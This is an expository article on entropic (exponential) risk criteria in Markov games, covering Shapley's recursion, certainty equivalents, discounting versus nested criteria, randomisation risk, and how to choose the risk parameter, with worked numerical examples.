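# Exponential (entropic) risk in Markov games: equilibrium existence and dynamic programming

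## Markov games and the exponential certainty equivalent

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models repeated interaction among several players. In each round, the players act simultaneously and collect rewards, and their actions, together with chance, determine a shared state that sets the terms of the next round. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) calls it the first general dynamic model of a game. Most of the theory since then assumes that each player maximizes expected total reward. In the games treated here, each player instead evaluates the random total reward by taking its exponential, averaging, and taking the logarithm of the result. A parameter in the exponent determines whether the player dislikes or welcomes spread around the mean, and how strongly. This criterion is called exponential, entropic or risk-sensitive.

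### The game and its strategies

We define the game for two players and a set of states. In state s, player 1 chooses an action a and player 2 an action b, each from their own action set. Player 1 receives the reward r(s, a, b), and the transition kernel P(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability that the next state is s′. At each step, both players observe the current state, choose independently, and see each other's action before the game moves to the next state. With finitely many states and actions, the model needs no further conditions. *Zero-Sum Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Games* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2016) allows continuous states and actions, so it requires compact action sets and continuous rewards and transitions to ensure that optimal choices exist.

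A Markov game in which every player has only one action in each state is a Markov chain, and one with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under uncertainty. Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that once all the other players commit to fixed rules that depend only on the current state, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Most existence proofs and algorithms use this fact.

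A strategy assigns to every possible history of states and actions a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over the currently available actions. Mixing matters because the players move simultaneously, and in many games a predictable player loses. A pure strategy does not randomise. The number of histories grows rapidly with time, so much of the theory shows that simpler strategies suffice. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state and the time. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, so a player uses the same mixed action on every visit to that state.

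In a zero-sum game player 2 pays whatever player 1 receives. Write J(π, σ) for the worth of the game to player 1 when the players use strategies π and σ, under whichever criterion applies. The pair (π, σ) is a saddle point if

J(π′, σ) ≤ J(π, σ) ≤ J(π, σ′) for all strategies π′ and σ′.

The left inequality means that player 1 cannot gain by deviating alone, and the right one means the same for player 2. The game has a value if the most that player 1 can guarantee equals the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to. If a saddle point exists, the game has a value, and every saddle point gives that value.

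When the players have separate rewards r₁ and r₂, each has a separate criterion, J₁ or J₂, and the corresponding solution concept is Nash equilibrium, a strategy pair (π, σ) such that J₁(π, σ) ≥ J₁(π′, σ) and J₂(π, σ) ≥ J₂(π, σ′) for all π′ and σ′. A saddle point is the zero-sum case. Outside that case, a game need not have a single value, because it can have several Nash equilibria at which the players' criteria take quite different values.

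### Shapley's recursion for players who care only about the mean

Suppose that both players judge the total by its expectation, and that a reward t steps away counts βᵗ times its face value, for a discount factor β between 0 and 1. The value v(s) of the zero-sum game that starts in state s then satisfies the Shapley equation

v(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + β Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ].

The bracket is a matrix with one row for each action of player 1 and one column for each action of player 2. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The operator val gives the value of the one-step zero-sum game with this matrix. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this value exists in mixed actions. The equation therefore reduces the infinite-horizon game to one matrix game per state.

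Although v appears on both sides of the equation, a contraction argument shows that there is exactly one solution. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than d, the value of the matrix game changes by at most d. When two different guesses for v are put into the right-hand side, the matrix entries differ by at most β times the largest gap between the guesses, so the outputs do too. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest gap by at most β, and repeated passes from any starting guess converge to the solution. If each player then uses, in every state, an optimal mixed action of that state's matrix game, the two strategies form a stationary saddle point. When the game lasts a fixed number of steps, the same recursion runs backwards from the end, and the optimal strategies are Markov.

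*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The players' choices matter in only one state, where player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give a reward of 0, and the game stays in that state. Top and Right, or Bottom and Left, give player 1 a reward of 1 now and at every later step. Bottom and Right give 0 forever. With β = 0.75, a perpetual reward of 1 is worth 4, so if v is the value of the state, its matrix has rows (0.75v, 4) and (4, 0). Starting from v = 0 and repeatedly replacing v with the value of this matrix gives 2, 2.46, 2.60 and 2.64, converging to 8/3. At v = 8/3 the top-left entry is 2, and player 1 plays Top and player 2 plays Left, each with probability 2/3.

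Shapley's original game stopped at every step with some positive probability instead of discounting rewards, and the smallest such probability played the role of 1 − β in the contraction (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*). A constant stopping probability of 1 − β is equivalent to a discount factor of β for players who care only about the mean, but not for players who also care about spread. For example, a reward of 1 per step discounted at 0.75 adds up to exactly 4, while the same stream without discounting, stopped after each step with probability 1/4, adds up to 4 on average with a variance of 12. Anyone adapting a risk-neutral model to a risk-sensitive setting therefore has to decide whether its discount factor represented discounting or random stopping.

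### The certainty equivalent and its sign

For a random reward X and a risk parameter γ other than zero, the entropic certainty equivalent is

ρ(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γX)].

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a player with parameter γ values the same as X, in the same units as the rewards. The expectation inside the logarithm, E[exp(γX)], is the exponential value. For rewards, a negative γ means risk aversion and a positive γ means risk-seeking. If rewards are bounded and the horizon is finite or discounted, the expectation is finite for every γ. With unbounded rewards it can be infinite, and the criterion then needs extra conditions.

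Much of the literature uses costs instead of rewards. For a random cost C the corresponding quantity is (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)], and a positive θ means risk aversion because the exponential magnifies large costs. Setting X = −C and γ = −θ turns one formula into the negative of the other, so minimising the cost version is the same as maximising the reward version, and the two conventions describe the same preferences. Bäuerle and Rieder use γ for rewards, as here. Basu and Ghosh (2016), in *Nonzero-sum Risk-sensitive Stochastic Games on a Countable State Space*, and Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for zero-sum stochastic games with the risk-sensitive average criterion*, use a positive θ for costs. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in their useful survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, use the opposite sign convention for rewards. They put a minus sign in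 the exponent, so their risk-averse players have a positive γ. The formulas below follow the convention of the two preceding paragraphs.

The certainty equivalent is monotone, meaning that ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) whenever X is never smaller than Y. This is immediate for positive γ. For negative γ, the exponential reverses the order and dividing by γ restores it. Adding a sure amount c to X also adds c to the certainty equivalent, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c, because the exponential value is multiplied by exp(γc), the logarithm turns that factor into an added γc, and dividing by γ leaves c. In particular, ρ(c) = c.

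The shift property is the main reason for choosing an exponential over another curved utility function. Economists measure local risk aversion by −u″/u′, where u is the utility function, and for an exponential this ratio is the constant −γ. The ratio is constant only for exponential utilities and for linear ones, where it is zero. In a game, this means that the rewards a player has already collected add the same amount to the value of every remaining option, so they don't affect the comparison. With almost any other utility, the player would have to remember the running total, because players with different totals would take different risks in the same state. Bäuerle and Rieder note that optimal strategies depend on history for certainty equivalents in general, but that for the exponential one the value stays the same if the players restrict themselves to Markov strategies. Constant risk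 aversion allows a recursion on the original state space, but it is a strong assumption about people, whose attitudes to a given bet plausibly change with wealth.

As γ tends to zero the certainty equivalent tends to the mean, which is why γ = 0 conventionally stands for the risk-neutral player even though the formula divides by zero there. Expanding the logarithm for small γ gives

ρ(X) ≈ E[X] + (γ/2) Var(X),

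with an error of order γ². A risk-averse player subtracts a multiple of the variance and a risk-seeking one adds it. The expansion explains the sign of γ and gives a first feel for its size, but it is a poor substitute for the criterion itself. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz motivate risk aversion with a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, against a sure 50. Most people take the 50, although the means are equal. For that lottery, whose variance is 47,500, the two formulas give:

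| γ | Certainty equivalent | Mean + (γ/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 5.1 | −187.5 |
| −0.001 | 32.1 | 26.3 |
| −0.0001 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| 0 (limit) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| 0.01 | 700.5 | 287.5 |

At γ = −0.01, the approximation assigns a value of −187.5 to a lottery that can never lose money. The exact certainty equivalent always lies between the worst and best outcomes because it is monotone. The approximation requires the product of γ and the range of X to be small, not just γ. With a prize of 1000, even γ = −0.001 gives the winning outcome an exponent of −1. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on preferences as multiplying γ by ten, so a value of γ means little without the units of the reward. Beyond accounting for variance, the exponential reweights the outcomes through the tilted distribution.

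In Renault's example, the risk-neutral saddle point leaves player 1 with nothing one time in five, and otherwise with 4, 3, 2.25 or less, depending on how long the players stay in the live state. The mean is 8/3, about 2.67. For a player 1 with γ = −1, the certainty equivalent is only about 1.40, mostly because of the one-in-five chance of getting nothing. All of this risk comes from the players' own randomisation, so a strategy that is optimal for the mean need not be optimal for the certainty equivalent. In the Shapley equation, multiplication by exp(γr) therefore replaces the addition of r.

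### From exponential decision processes to games

Basu and Ghosh trace the exponential criterion to a page of Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957). Howard and Matheson (1972) gave the first thorough treatment in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, and the field took the term "risk-sensitive" from them. They studied a single decision maker with constant risk sensitivity. For processes of finite duration, they computed the best certainty equivalent by value iteration, working backwards from the end. For infinite duration, they developed a policy iteration, which evaluates a stationary policy, improves it and repeats, to find the stationary policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step. They assumed that there are finitely many states and that, under every policy, the chain can get from any state to any other and does not fall into a fixed cycle. Uriel Rothblum later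 removed the requirement that every state be reachable from every other.

Games first entered the study of exponential risk through control engineering, as a mathematical equivalent of a one-player problem. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied linear systems with Gaussian noise whose controller minimises the expected exponential of a quadratic cost. Without the exponential, the best controller is the same however noisy the system is. Engineers call this the certainty equivalence principle, which is unrelated to the certainty equivalent above. With the exponential, the best controller is still linear, but it depends on the covariance of the noise. Jacobson showed that it coincides with the solution of a deterministic quadratic game in which a second player replaces the noise. That player works against a risk-averse controller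 and cooperates with a risk-seeking one. Bäuerle and Rieder interpret zero-sum Markov games similarly. In their interpretation, when player 1 is risk-averse, player 2 often represents nature, and the game becomes a kind of worst-case planning.

Results for actual opponents stayed sparse for decades and mostly covered special structures, such as quadratic costs or a finite horizon. M. B. Klompstra (2000), for instance, studied Nash equilibria between two players with quadratic-exponential costs. Basu and Ghosh say they were the first to treat general zero-sum games over an infinite horizon. Their *Zero-Sum Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Differential Games* (2012) proved that values and saddle points exist in continuous time for both discounted and long-run average payoffs. Their *Zero-sum risk-sensitive stochastic games on a countable state space* (2014) turned to discrete time. It established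 saddle points in Markov strategies for discounted costs and, provided that the chain's dependence on its starting state fades at a uniform rate, in stationary strategies for long-run average costs.

In Shapley's discounted games, players are risk-neutral and need only stationary strategies. Under the exponential criterion, discounting later rewards has the same effect as shrinking the risk parameter, so players effectively become closer to risk-neutral as the game goes on, and their strategies have to take time into account.

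Bäuerle and Rieder point to two restrictions in the discrete-time work of 2014. Inside the exponential, that work replaced the cost of each step with its average over the players' mixed actions, which leaves out the risk that mixing creates. Later in the analysis, it also assumed that the cost did not depend on the actions. Bäuerle and Rieder's 2016 theorems dropped both restrictions and covered general state spaces. At about the same time, Basu and Ghosh extended the theory to players with separate costs and proved that Nash equilibria exist in that setting. Work on computation came later, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm that computes even approximate saddle points for the long-run average game, including the case of finitely many states.

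## Choosing the criterion: which total is exponentiated and whose risk attitude counts

Researchers using the exponential criterion optimise different quantities. Some exponentiate a finite total, others a discounted sum or a long-run average. Some treat a player's own randomising as a source of risk, while others average over it. Both players share one risk parameter in some models and have separate ones in others. These choices affect which strategies are optimal, and the choice of risk parameters can turn a zero-sum game into a general-sum one.

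### Total, discounted sum, nested value or average

Write rₜ for a player's reward at step t, and ρ(X; γ) for the certainty equivalent of X at risk parameter γ. In a game that ends after n steps, the simplest criterion is the certainty equivalent of the total,

ρ(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁; γ).

This fits a game that ends with a final balance, but the sum can also run over an infinite horizon. If a risk-averse player's rewards are never negative, the exponential of γ times the total lies between 0 and 1 on every path. The certainty equivalent therefore stays meaningful even when the mean is infinite, as Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*. For example, a player who receives 1 at every step forever with probability 1/2, and otherwise nothing, has an infinite expected total, but at γ = −1 the certainty equivalent is ln 2, about 0.69.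 A coin flip between 0 and 8 has almost the same certainty equivalent, so raising the prize from 8 to infinity makes little difference to the player at this γ.

With discounting, there are two natural criteria. The discounted sum puts the present value of the whole stream into the exponent:

ρ(r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …; γ).

The nested criterion instead applies the certainty equivalent afresh at every step, to the value of the next state, and discounts the result. For fixed strategies, and leaving aside the randomness of the current actions, the nested value V and the discounted-sum value W satisfy

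V(s) = r(s) + β ρ(V(s′); γ),

W(s; γ) = r(s) + β ρ(W(s′; βγ); βγ),

where s′ is the random next state. The only difference is that the discounted sum passes the smaller parameter βγ to the next step, while the nested criterion keeps γ. A bet X that pays out at step t, with its outcome unknown until then, is therefore worth βᵗρ(X; γβᵗ) under the discounted sum and βᵗρ(X; γ) under the nested criterion. A player with the nested criterion is as cautious about a distant bet as about one today. The recursion looks the same at every step, and in one-player problems a stationary strategy is optimal.

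Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate the difference with a 1976 example from Jaquette. At every other step, a single decision maker picks one of two gambles. The bold gamble pays 8 or nothing one step later, with equal chances. The cautious gamble pays 1 at once and, with probability 0.1, another 8 one step later. With β = 1/2 their means are 2 and 1.4, so a risk-neutral player always takes the bold one. At γ = −1, the nested criterion makes the cautious gamble optimal every time. Under the discounted sum, it is optimal to take the cautious gamble once and the bold one from then on, because the cautious gamble is better only when the effective parameter is below about −0.456, and by the second choice that parameter has shrunk from −1 to −0.25. The best certainty equivalent is 1.40 under the nested criterion and about 1.64 under the discounted sum, while the risk-neutral value is 2.67.

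A player who reached the second choice and solved the problem again with γ = −1 would take the cautious gamble again, abandoning the plan to switch gambles. To follow the plan, the player has to keep track of the reduced parameter. In a game, each player also has to know the other's reduced parameter, because the best reply depends on it.

The nested criterion removes this problem but makes values depend on when players learn the outcomes of chance events. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a player receives 8 or nothing at step 2, again with γ = −1 and β = 1/2. If the player learns the result only at step 2, the nested value is 0.17. If the player learns it at step 1, the nested value is 0.34, although the money arrives at the same time and the player can do nothing with the information. With the discounted sum, the value is 0.57 in both cases. So under the nested criterion, moving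 a chance event to an earlier transition can change the value of a game even if no player can react to the event.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz find the discounted-sum criterion somewhat easier to motivate because it is the certainty equivalent of an actual random amount. Economists often prefer the nested form, for instance in models of precautionary saving. Without discounting, the two recursions coincide.

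The undiscounted exponential criterion therefore depends only on the distribution of the total and is also time-consistent, meaning that a plan that is optimal today remains optimal when the player re-solves the problem later. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* that the entropic measure is the only dynamic risk measure with both properties that is also "relevant", which roughly means that every possible loss affects the measured risk. The theorem is a strong argument for the exponential criterion only if one accepts that the timing of news should not matter. Beiglbock, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) stress this condition in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic …* and show that a weaker requirement, which takes account of when risks resolve, allows a whole family of measures built by nesting one-step measures.

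Huang, Pham and Haskell (2019) brought nested measures of this general kind, known as Markov risk measures, to games with any finite number of players in *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*. A player with costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on minimises

R(c₀ + β R(c₁ + β R(c₂ + …))),

where R is a one-step risk measure. Their axioms require that doubling every cost doubles the measured risk. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a worst fraction of outcomes, satisfies this axiom. The entropic measure does not, so their results do not carry over to it directly. Nesting also changes what CVaR means. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) proves that, for the class of measures that includes CVaR, the nested version can depend on the distribution of the total alone only if the measure is the plain expectation or the worst case. A nested CVaR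 is therefore not the CVaR of the total.

For games with no natural end and no reason to discount, the usual criterion is the long-run average,

lim sup (1/n) ρ(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁; γ) as n grows.

The criterion takes the certainty equivalent of the total reward first and then divides by n. If a player wins or loses 1 on an independent fair coin at every step and γ = −1, this gives −0.434 for every n. Averaging the rewards before taking the certainty equivalent would give a result that tends to 0 as n grows, because the average becomes almost certain. The long-run criterion therefore still reflects risk, but it can give great weight to states that the game eventually leaves. Suppose a state gives a reward of −1 per step, and at each step the game leaves it for good with probability 0.1, after which rewards are zero. The risk-neutral average reward is 0, but at γ = −1 the criterion gives −0.89,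 because the exponential of the accumulated loss grows faster than the probability of a long stay shrinks. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz warn that the optimal long-run value can depend on the starting state when there are such transient states.

### Whether a player's own randomising counts as risk

When players randomize their actions, the reward is random even if nothing else is. Basu and Ghosh's 2014 paper on zero-sum games removes this risk by averaging the reward over the players' actions before exponentiating. Bäuerle and Rieder instead exponentiate the reward that the player actually receives, as do Basu and Ghosh in their later paper on players with separate costs.

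*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) gives two intermediate versions, in which players are averse to their opponents' mixing but not to their own. In the "aggregate" version, a player averages the reward over their own actions and then takes the certainty equivalent over the opponents' actions. In the "action-dependent" version, a player takes a certainty equivalent for each of their own actions and then averages the results.

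The versions can differ even in sign. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If both players show heads with probability 0.75 and player 1 has γ = −1, the game is worth the following to player 1:

| Treatment of mixing | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|
| Average over both players' mixing before exponentiating | 0.250 |
| Aggregate: average over own mixing, then certainty equivalent over the opponent's | 0.143 |
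| Action-dependent: certainty equivalent for each own action, then average | −0.155 |
| Certainty equivalent of the realised reward | −0.223 |

Averaging the reward over all mixing before exponentiating makes sense if a mixed action describes a division, such as traffic split between two routes, or if each step represents many small plays whose results even out. In a single play with real stakes, the player bears the risk from their own randomisation, so the criterion should exponentiate the realised reward.

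Mazumdar and colleagues have a mathematical reason for leaving out a player's own mixing. They cite earlier work showing that if players are averse to all randomness, including their own, an equilibrium may not exist even in mixed strategies. Many risk measures penalise mixing itself. For example, a player who maximises the mean minus half the variance gives a score of 0 to both a sure 0 and a gamble with mean 1 and variance 2. Tossing a fair coin between them scores −0.125 because the coin adds variance, so the player may refuse a mixture that an equilibrium needs.

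The exponential does not have this defect. In a one-step game where player 1 uses the mixed action μ and player 2 uses ν, the exponential value is

Σ μ(a) ν(b) exp(γ r(a, b)), summed over all actions a and b.

The expected value of exp(γr) is linear in μ for fixed ν and in ν for fixed μ, so a mixture of two actions with the same certainty equivalent also has that certainty equivalent. Taking the logarithm and dividing by γ keeps the ranking of strategies if γ is positive and reverses it if γ is negative. The players therefore effectively face an ordinary matrix game with exponentiated entries, in which a risk-averse player 1 minimises the exponential value and a risk-seeking one maximises it. For games with more steps, Bäuerle and Rieder multiply the transition probabilities by exp(γr). The resulting weights no longer sum to one, but the expression remains linear in each mixed action, so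 the usual minimax theorem applies without averaging the rewards first.

CVaR lacks this linearity, which casts doubt on one published result. Huang and colleagues count the player's own mixing as part of the risk and state that an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists for a class of risk measures that includes CVaR. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which needs every mixture of best replies to be a best reply. Suppose a player minimises the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. One action gives a loss of exactly 1, and another gives a loss of 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Both actions have a CVaR of 1, but an even mixture of them has a CVaR of 1.25, so the mixture is not a best reply. Anyone using the theorem with CVaR should check this step first.

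### Whose attitude counts

Suppose two players bet 1 on a fair coin. Player 1 receives X, which is 1 or −1, and player 2 receives −X. If both players have γ = −1, each values the bet at −ln((e + e⁻¹)/2), about −0.434. The payments sum to zero, but the values sum to about −0.87. Both players would prefer to call off the bet. Players in a zero-sum game can never both prefer the same change, so this game is general-sum.

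For small bets, two players with parameters γ₁ and γ₂ have values that sum to about ½(γ₁ + γ₂)Var(X). This vanishes for every bet only if γ₂ = −γ₁, and in that case the sum is zero exactly, because

−ρ(X; γ) = ρ(−X; −γ).

The game stays zero-sum only if both players use the same certainty equivalent, which one maximises and the other minimises. Bäuerle and Rieder set up their game this way. If player 1 is risk-averse, player 2 acts like a risk-seeker over the same money and, at γ = −1, values the coin bet at +0.434. This is a sensible way to model a worst-case opponent, but it models two cautious traders poorly.

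A game that is no longer zero-sum can still be a pure conflict. If the only possible outcomes are winning 1 and losing 1, and players exponentiate the realised reward, each player just wants a higher chance of winning, whatever their risk parameters. With more varied outcomes, or with the aggregate treatment of mixing, the game may not be a pure conflict. Mazumdar and colleagues give an example in which player 2 pays player 1 one unit if their actions match and nothing otherwise. Suppose player 1 has γ = −10, player 2 has γ = −1, and player 2 chooses the first action with probability 0.3. If player 1 raises the probability of the first action from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected payment falls from 0.66 to 0.50. But player 1's certainty equivalent rises from 0.22 to 0.50, because the even mixture gives the same average reward against either action of player 2. The certainty equivalent of player 2's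 payment falls from 0.67 to 0.52, so both players gain from the change.

A game between two risk-averse opponents therefore calls for Nash equilibrium, even if every payment goes from one to the other. Basu and Ghosh model such players with separate costs and a common θ > 0. If one player's cost is the negative of the other's, both players are still risk-averse, so the game differs from the zero-sum game of 2014. *Finding equilibria* (2025) gives every player a separate risk parameter, so the same game can include both pessimists and optimists. These games are more realistic, but they may not have a single value, and minimax arguments do not apply to them in general.

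### What other risk measures require

Under the exponential criterion, past reward does not affect the comparison between actions. For a general utility of the discounted sum, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz have to add both the reward collected so far and the current discount weight βᵗ to the state. An exponential utility requires only the weight, or neither if rewards are not discounted. The simplification is greater in a general-sum game, where the players might otherwise have to track a running total for each player.

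CVaR shows what happens when the past does matter. For a random reward X and a fraction α, it is the largest value over all thresholds η of

η − (1/α) E[max(η − X, 0)].

The player first fixes the best η and then tries to keep the expected shortfall below it small. How much risk to take depends on how far the running total is from η. After enough bad luck, the total is certain to end below η. Every further unit of reward then reduces the shortfall by one unit, so the player stops being careful and maximises the mean. This behaviour, which Baier and colleagues describe as reckless, follows directly from the criterion.

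When a single player collects an undiscounted total, an optimal strategy for variance penalties, quantiles or CVaR can need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the model. Trade-offs between mean and variance can require both memory and randomisation. The entropic measure requires neither, even against an opponent, provided that the players move in turns. Variance penalties can also lower a strategy's score when an already excellent outcome improves.

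Other risk measures have been used in games despite these difficulties. For example, one paper that builds on Basu and Ghosh's zero-sum work is about zero-sum games with average value-at-risk, another name for CVaR. CVaR also has a practical advantage over the exponential, because α is a fraction and, unlike γ, doesn't need to be rescaled when amounts are converted from dollars to cents.

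## Choosing the risk parameter: how much weight rare outcomes receive

The clearest way to judge a value of γ is to compare each outcome's probability under the tilted distribution with its original probability.

### A lottery with a rare prize

*Finding equilibria* compares a sure payment of 1 with a lottery that pays 40 with probability 1/40 and otherwise nothing. Both have a mean of 1. Tilting multiplies the probability of each outcome x by exp(γx) and then rescales. The odds of winning start at 1 to 39, and tilting multiplies them by exp(40γ). At γ = 0.1 that factor is about 55, which raises the chance of winning from 2.5% to 58%.

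| γ | Certainty equivalent | Mean + (γ/2) × variance | Tilted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.25 | −0.95 | 0.05% |
| −0.01 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.7% |
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 8.50 | 2.95 | 58% |

(The paper defines its risk parameter with the opposite sign, and its printed formula for the lottery omits a factor of 1/40.)

The variance is 39, so at γ = ±0.1 the mean-variance approximation moves the value up or down by 1.95. It fails here, as it did for the prize of 1000, because γ times the prize is not small. The exact values are not symmetric about the mean because the lottery has a rare large gain and no rare large loss. The asymmetry reverses for a seller who has to pay the prize. A risk-averse seller with γ = −0.1 values the obligation at −8.50, and so would want at least 8.50 for a ticket with an expected payout of 1.

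### The dual formula: a player who distorts the odds at a price

Write P for the original distribution of X, T for the tilted one and Z for the exponential value E[exp(γX)], so that T(x) = P(x) exp(γx)/Z. The relative entropy of a distribution Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)), summed over the outcomes x.

It is zero if Q = P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out. Since ln(T(x)/P(x)) = γx − ln Z, averaging over any Q with finite relative entropy gives

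D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖T) + γ E_Q[X] − ln Z.

Dividing by γ and rearranging gives

ρ(X) = E_Q[X] − D(Q‖P)/γ + D(Q‖T)/γ.

The last term vanishes when Q = T and otherwise has the sign of γ. Dropping it therefore gives an upper bound on ρ(X) for negative γ and a lower bound for positive γ, and in both cases Q = T attains the bound:

ρ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + D(Q‖P)/|γ| } for γ < 0,

ρ(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − D(Q‖P)/γ } for γ > 0.

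This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states for any distribution with a finite exponential value. *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024) writes the formula with a minimum for both signs of γ, but the minimum is correct only when γ is negative.

The formula amounts to adding a player who chooses the odds and incurs a penalty of 1/|γ| per unit of relative entropy. If the original player is risk-averse, the added player is an opponent. In the lottery at γ = −0.1, the opponent cuts the chance of winning to 0.05%, which lowers the expected prize to 0.02, and incurs a penalty of 0.23. The certainty equivalent is the sum of the two, 0.25. If the original player is risk-seeking, the added player is an ally. At γ = 0.1, the ally raises the expected prize to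 23.3 and incurs a penalty of 14.8, which is subtracted to give a certainty equivalent of 8.5.

In a zero-sum Markov game, the extra player helps player 2 if γ is negative and player 1 if it is positive. Without discounting, the extra player distorts one transition at a time. It reweights each possible next state by the exponential of γ times the certainty equivalent of the game from that state, and incurs a penalty at every step. Akian, Gaubert and colleagues (2019), in *The Operator Approach to Entropy Games*, use this idea to remove the exponential from a class of two-player games in which one player tries to raise the growth rate of an expected product and the other tries to lower it. They prove that such a game is equivalent to one with an ordinary average payoff, in which the maximising player also picks the transition probabilities and incurs a penalty equal to their relative entropy.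 The payoff becomes additive, but the maximising player now has a continuum of actions.

The same formula describes a player who cares only about the mean but doubts the model. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that a decision maker who plans for the worst Q, with a relative-entropy penalty for moving away from P, has the same preferences as a risk-averse one who trusts P. The two can't be distinguished by their choices, but the difference matters for choosing γ. The evidence for γ is how the player chooses between gambles with known odds if γ expresses risk aversion, and how well the data support P if it expresses distrust. In either case, a larger |γ| moves the odds further from P. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that as |γ| grows, the relative entropy of T from P rises at a rate of |γ| times the variance of X under T. One can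 therefore set a limit on relative entropy and solve for the γ that reaches it.

### When the certainty equivalent is infinite

Suppose a game costs a player 1 per step and continues after each step with probability 0.9. The total cost C has a mean of 10, and its exponential value is a geometric series,

E[exp(θC)] = 0.1 exp(θ) / (1 − 0.9 exp(θ)),

provided that 0.9 exp(θ) < 1. The certainty equivalent is 13.4 at θ = 0.05, 30.3 at θ = 0.1 and 54.6 at θ = 0.105. From θ = −ln 0.9, about 0.1054, it is infinite. The mean-variance approximation gives no warning, since at θ = 0.1 it is 14.5 and at θ = 0.2 only 19.

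The dual formula explains the threshold. An opponent who makes the game continue almost surely uses about −ln 0.9 units of relative entropy per step, and each unit carries a penalty of 1/θ. Every extra step adds 1 to the cost. When θ is above 0.1054, the penalty per step is less than 1, so the opponent always gains by prolonging the game.

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) uses a one-state process of this kind to show that the total-reward criterion can be unbounded even though the process is certain to stop. Replacing the random stopping with a discount factor of 0.9 would hide the problem, because the total cost would then be exactly 10 for every θ.

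In general, the certainty equivalent is finite exactly when E[exp(γX)] is finite. For negative γ only large losses can violate this condition, and for positive γ only large gains can. A normal distribution satisfies it for every γ. A distribution with an exponential tail, like the cost above, satisfies it up to a threshold, and one with a heavier tail, such as a lognormal cost, violates it for every positive θ. For a finite Markov chain that eventually stops, the condition can be checked with a matrix over the states other than the stopped one. Each entry is the transition probability multiplied by the exponential of θ times the cost of that step. If every state is reachable and can lead to a stop, the certainty equivalent is finite exactly when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1.

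In a game, this condition has to hold for any strategy that opponents might use, not just the ones they are expected to use. If player 2 can raise the continuation probability from 0.9 to 0.91, the threshold for θ drops to 0.094, and a player with θ = 0.1 has an infinite certainty equivalent, even though the mean cost rises only from 10 to 11.1.

### Extreme values and units

For a random reward with finitely many outcomes, the certainty equivalent tends to the worst outcome of positive probability as γ goes to minus infinity, and to the best one as γ goes to plus infinity. In the lottery, these limits are 0 and 40. *Finding equilibria* builds an equilibrium concept on these limits. This concept has the advantage of not requiring exact probabilities, but it therefore gives a one-in-a-billion disaster as much weight as a likely one.

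How quickly the limit takes over depends on the probability of the extreme outcome. If the worst outcome m has probability p, then for negative γ

m ≤ ρ(X) ≤ m + ln(1/p)/|γ|.

The logarithm makes rarity a weak defence. Making a disaster a thousand times rarer raises the upper bound by only 6.9/|γ|.

Rescaling rewards acts like rescaling γ, so 1/|γ| has the same units as reward. For example, doubling the rewards gives ρ(2X; γ) = 2ρ(X; 2γ). In the lottery at γ = 0.1, doubling the prize from 40 to 80 raises the certainty equivalent from 8.5 to 43. At γ = −0.1, the same change has almost no effect because the player already gives the prize almost no weight.

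A tail bound makes 1/|γ| more concrete. For negative γ, Chernoff's inequality implies that the probability of ending at least d below the certainty equivalent is at most exp(−|γ|d). At γ = −0.1, the chance of ending 46 or more below it is at most about 1%. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) turn this into a way of choosing γ for a single decision maker with a finite horizon. They compute every policy that is optimal for some negative γ, then pick the one that does best on an interpretable measure, such as the probability of falling below a threshold.

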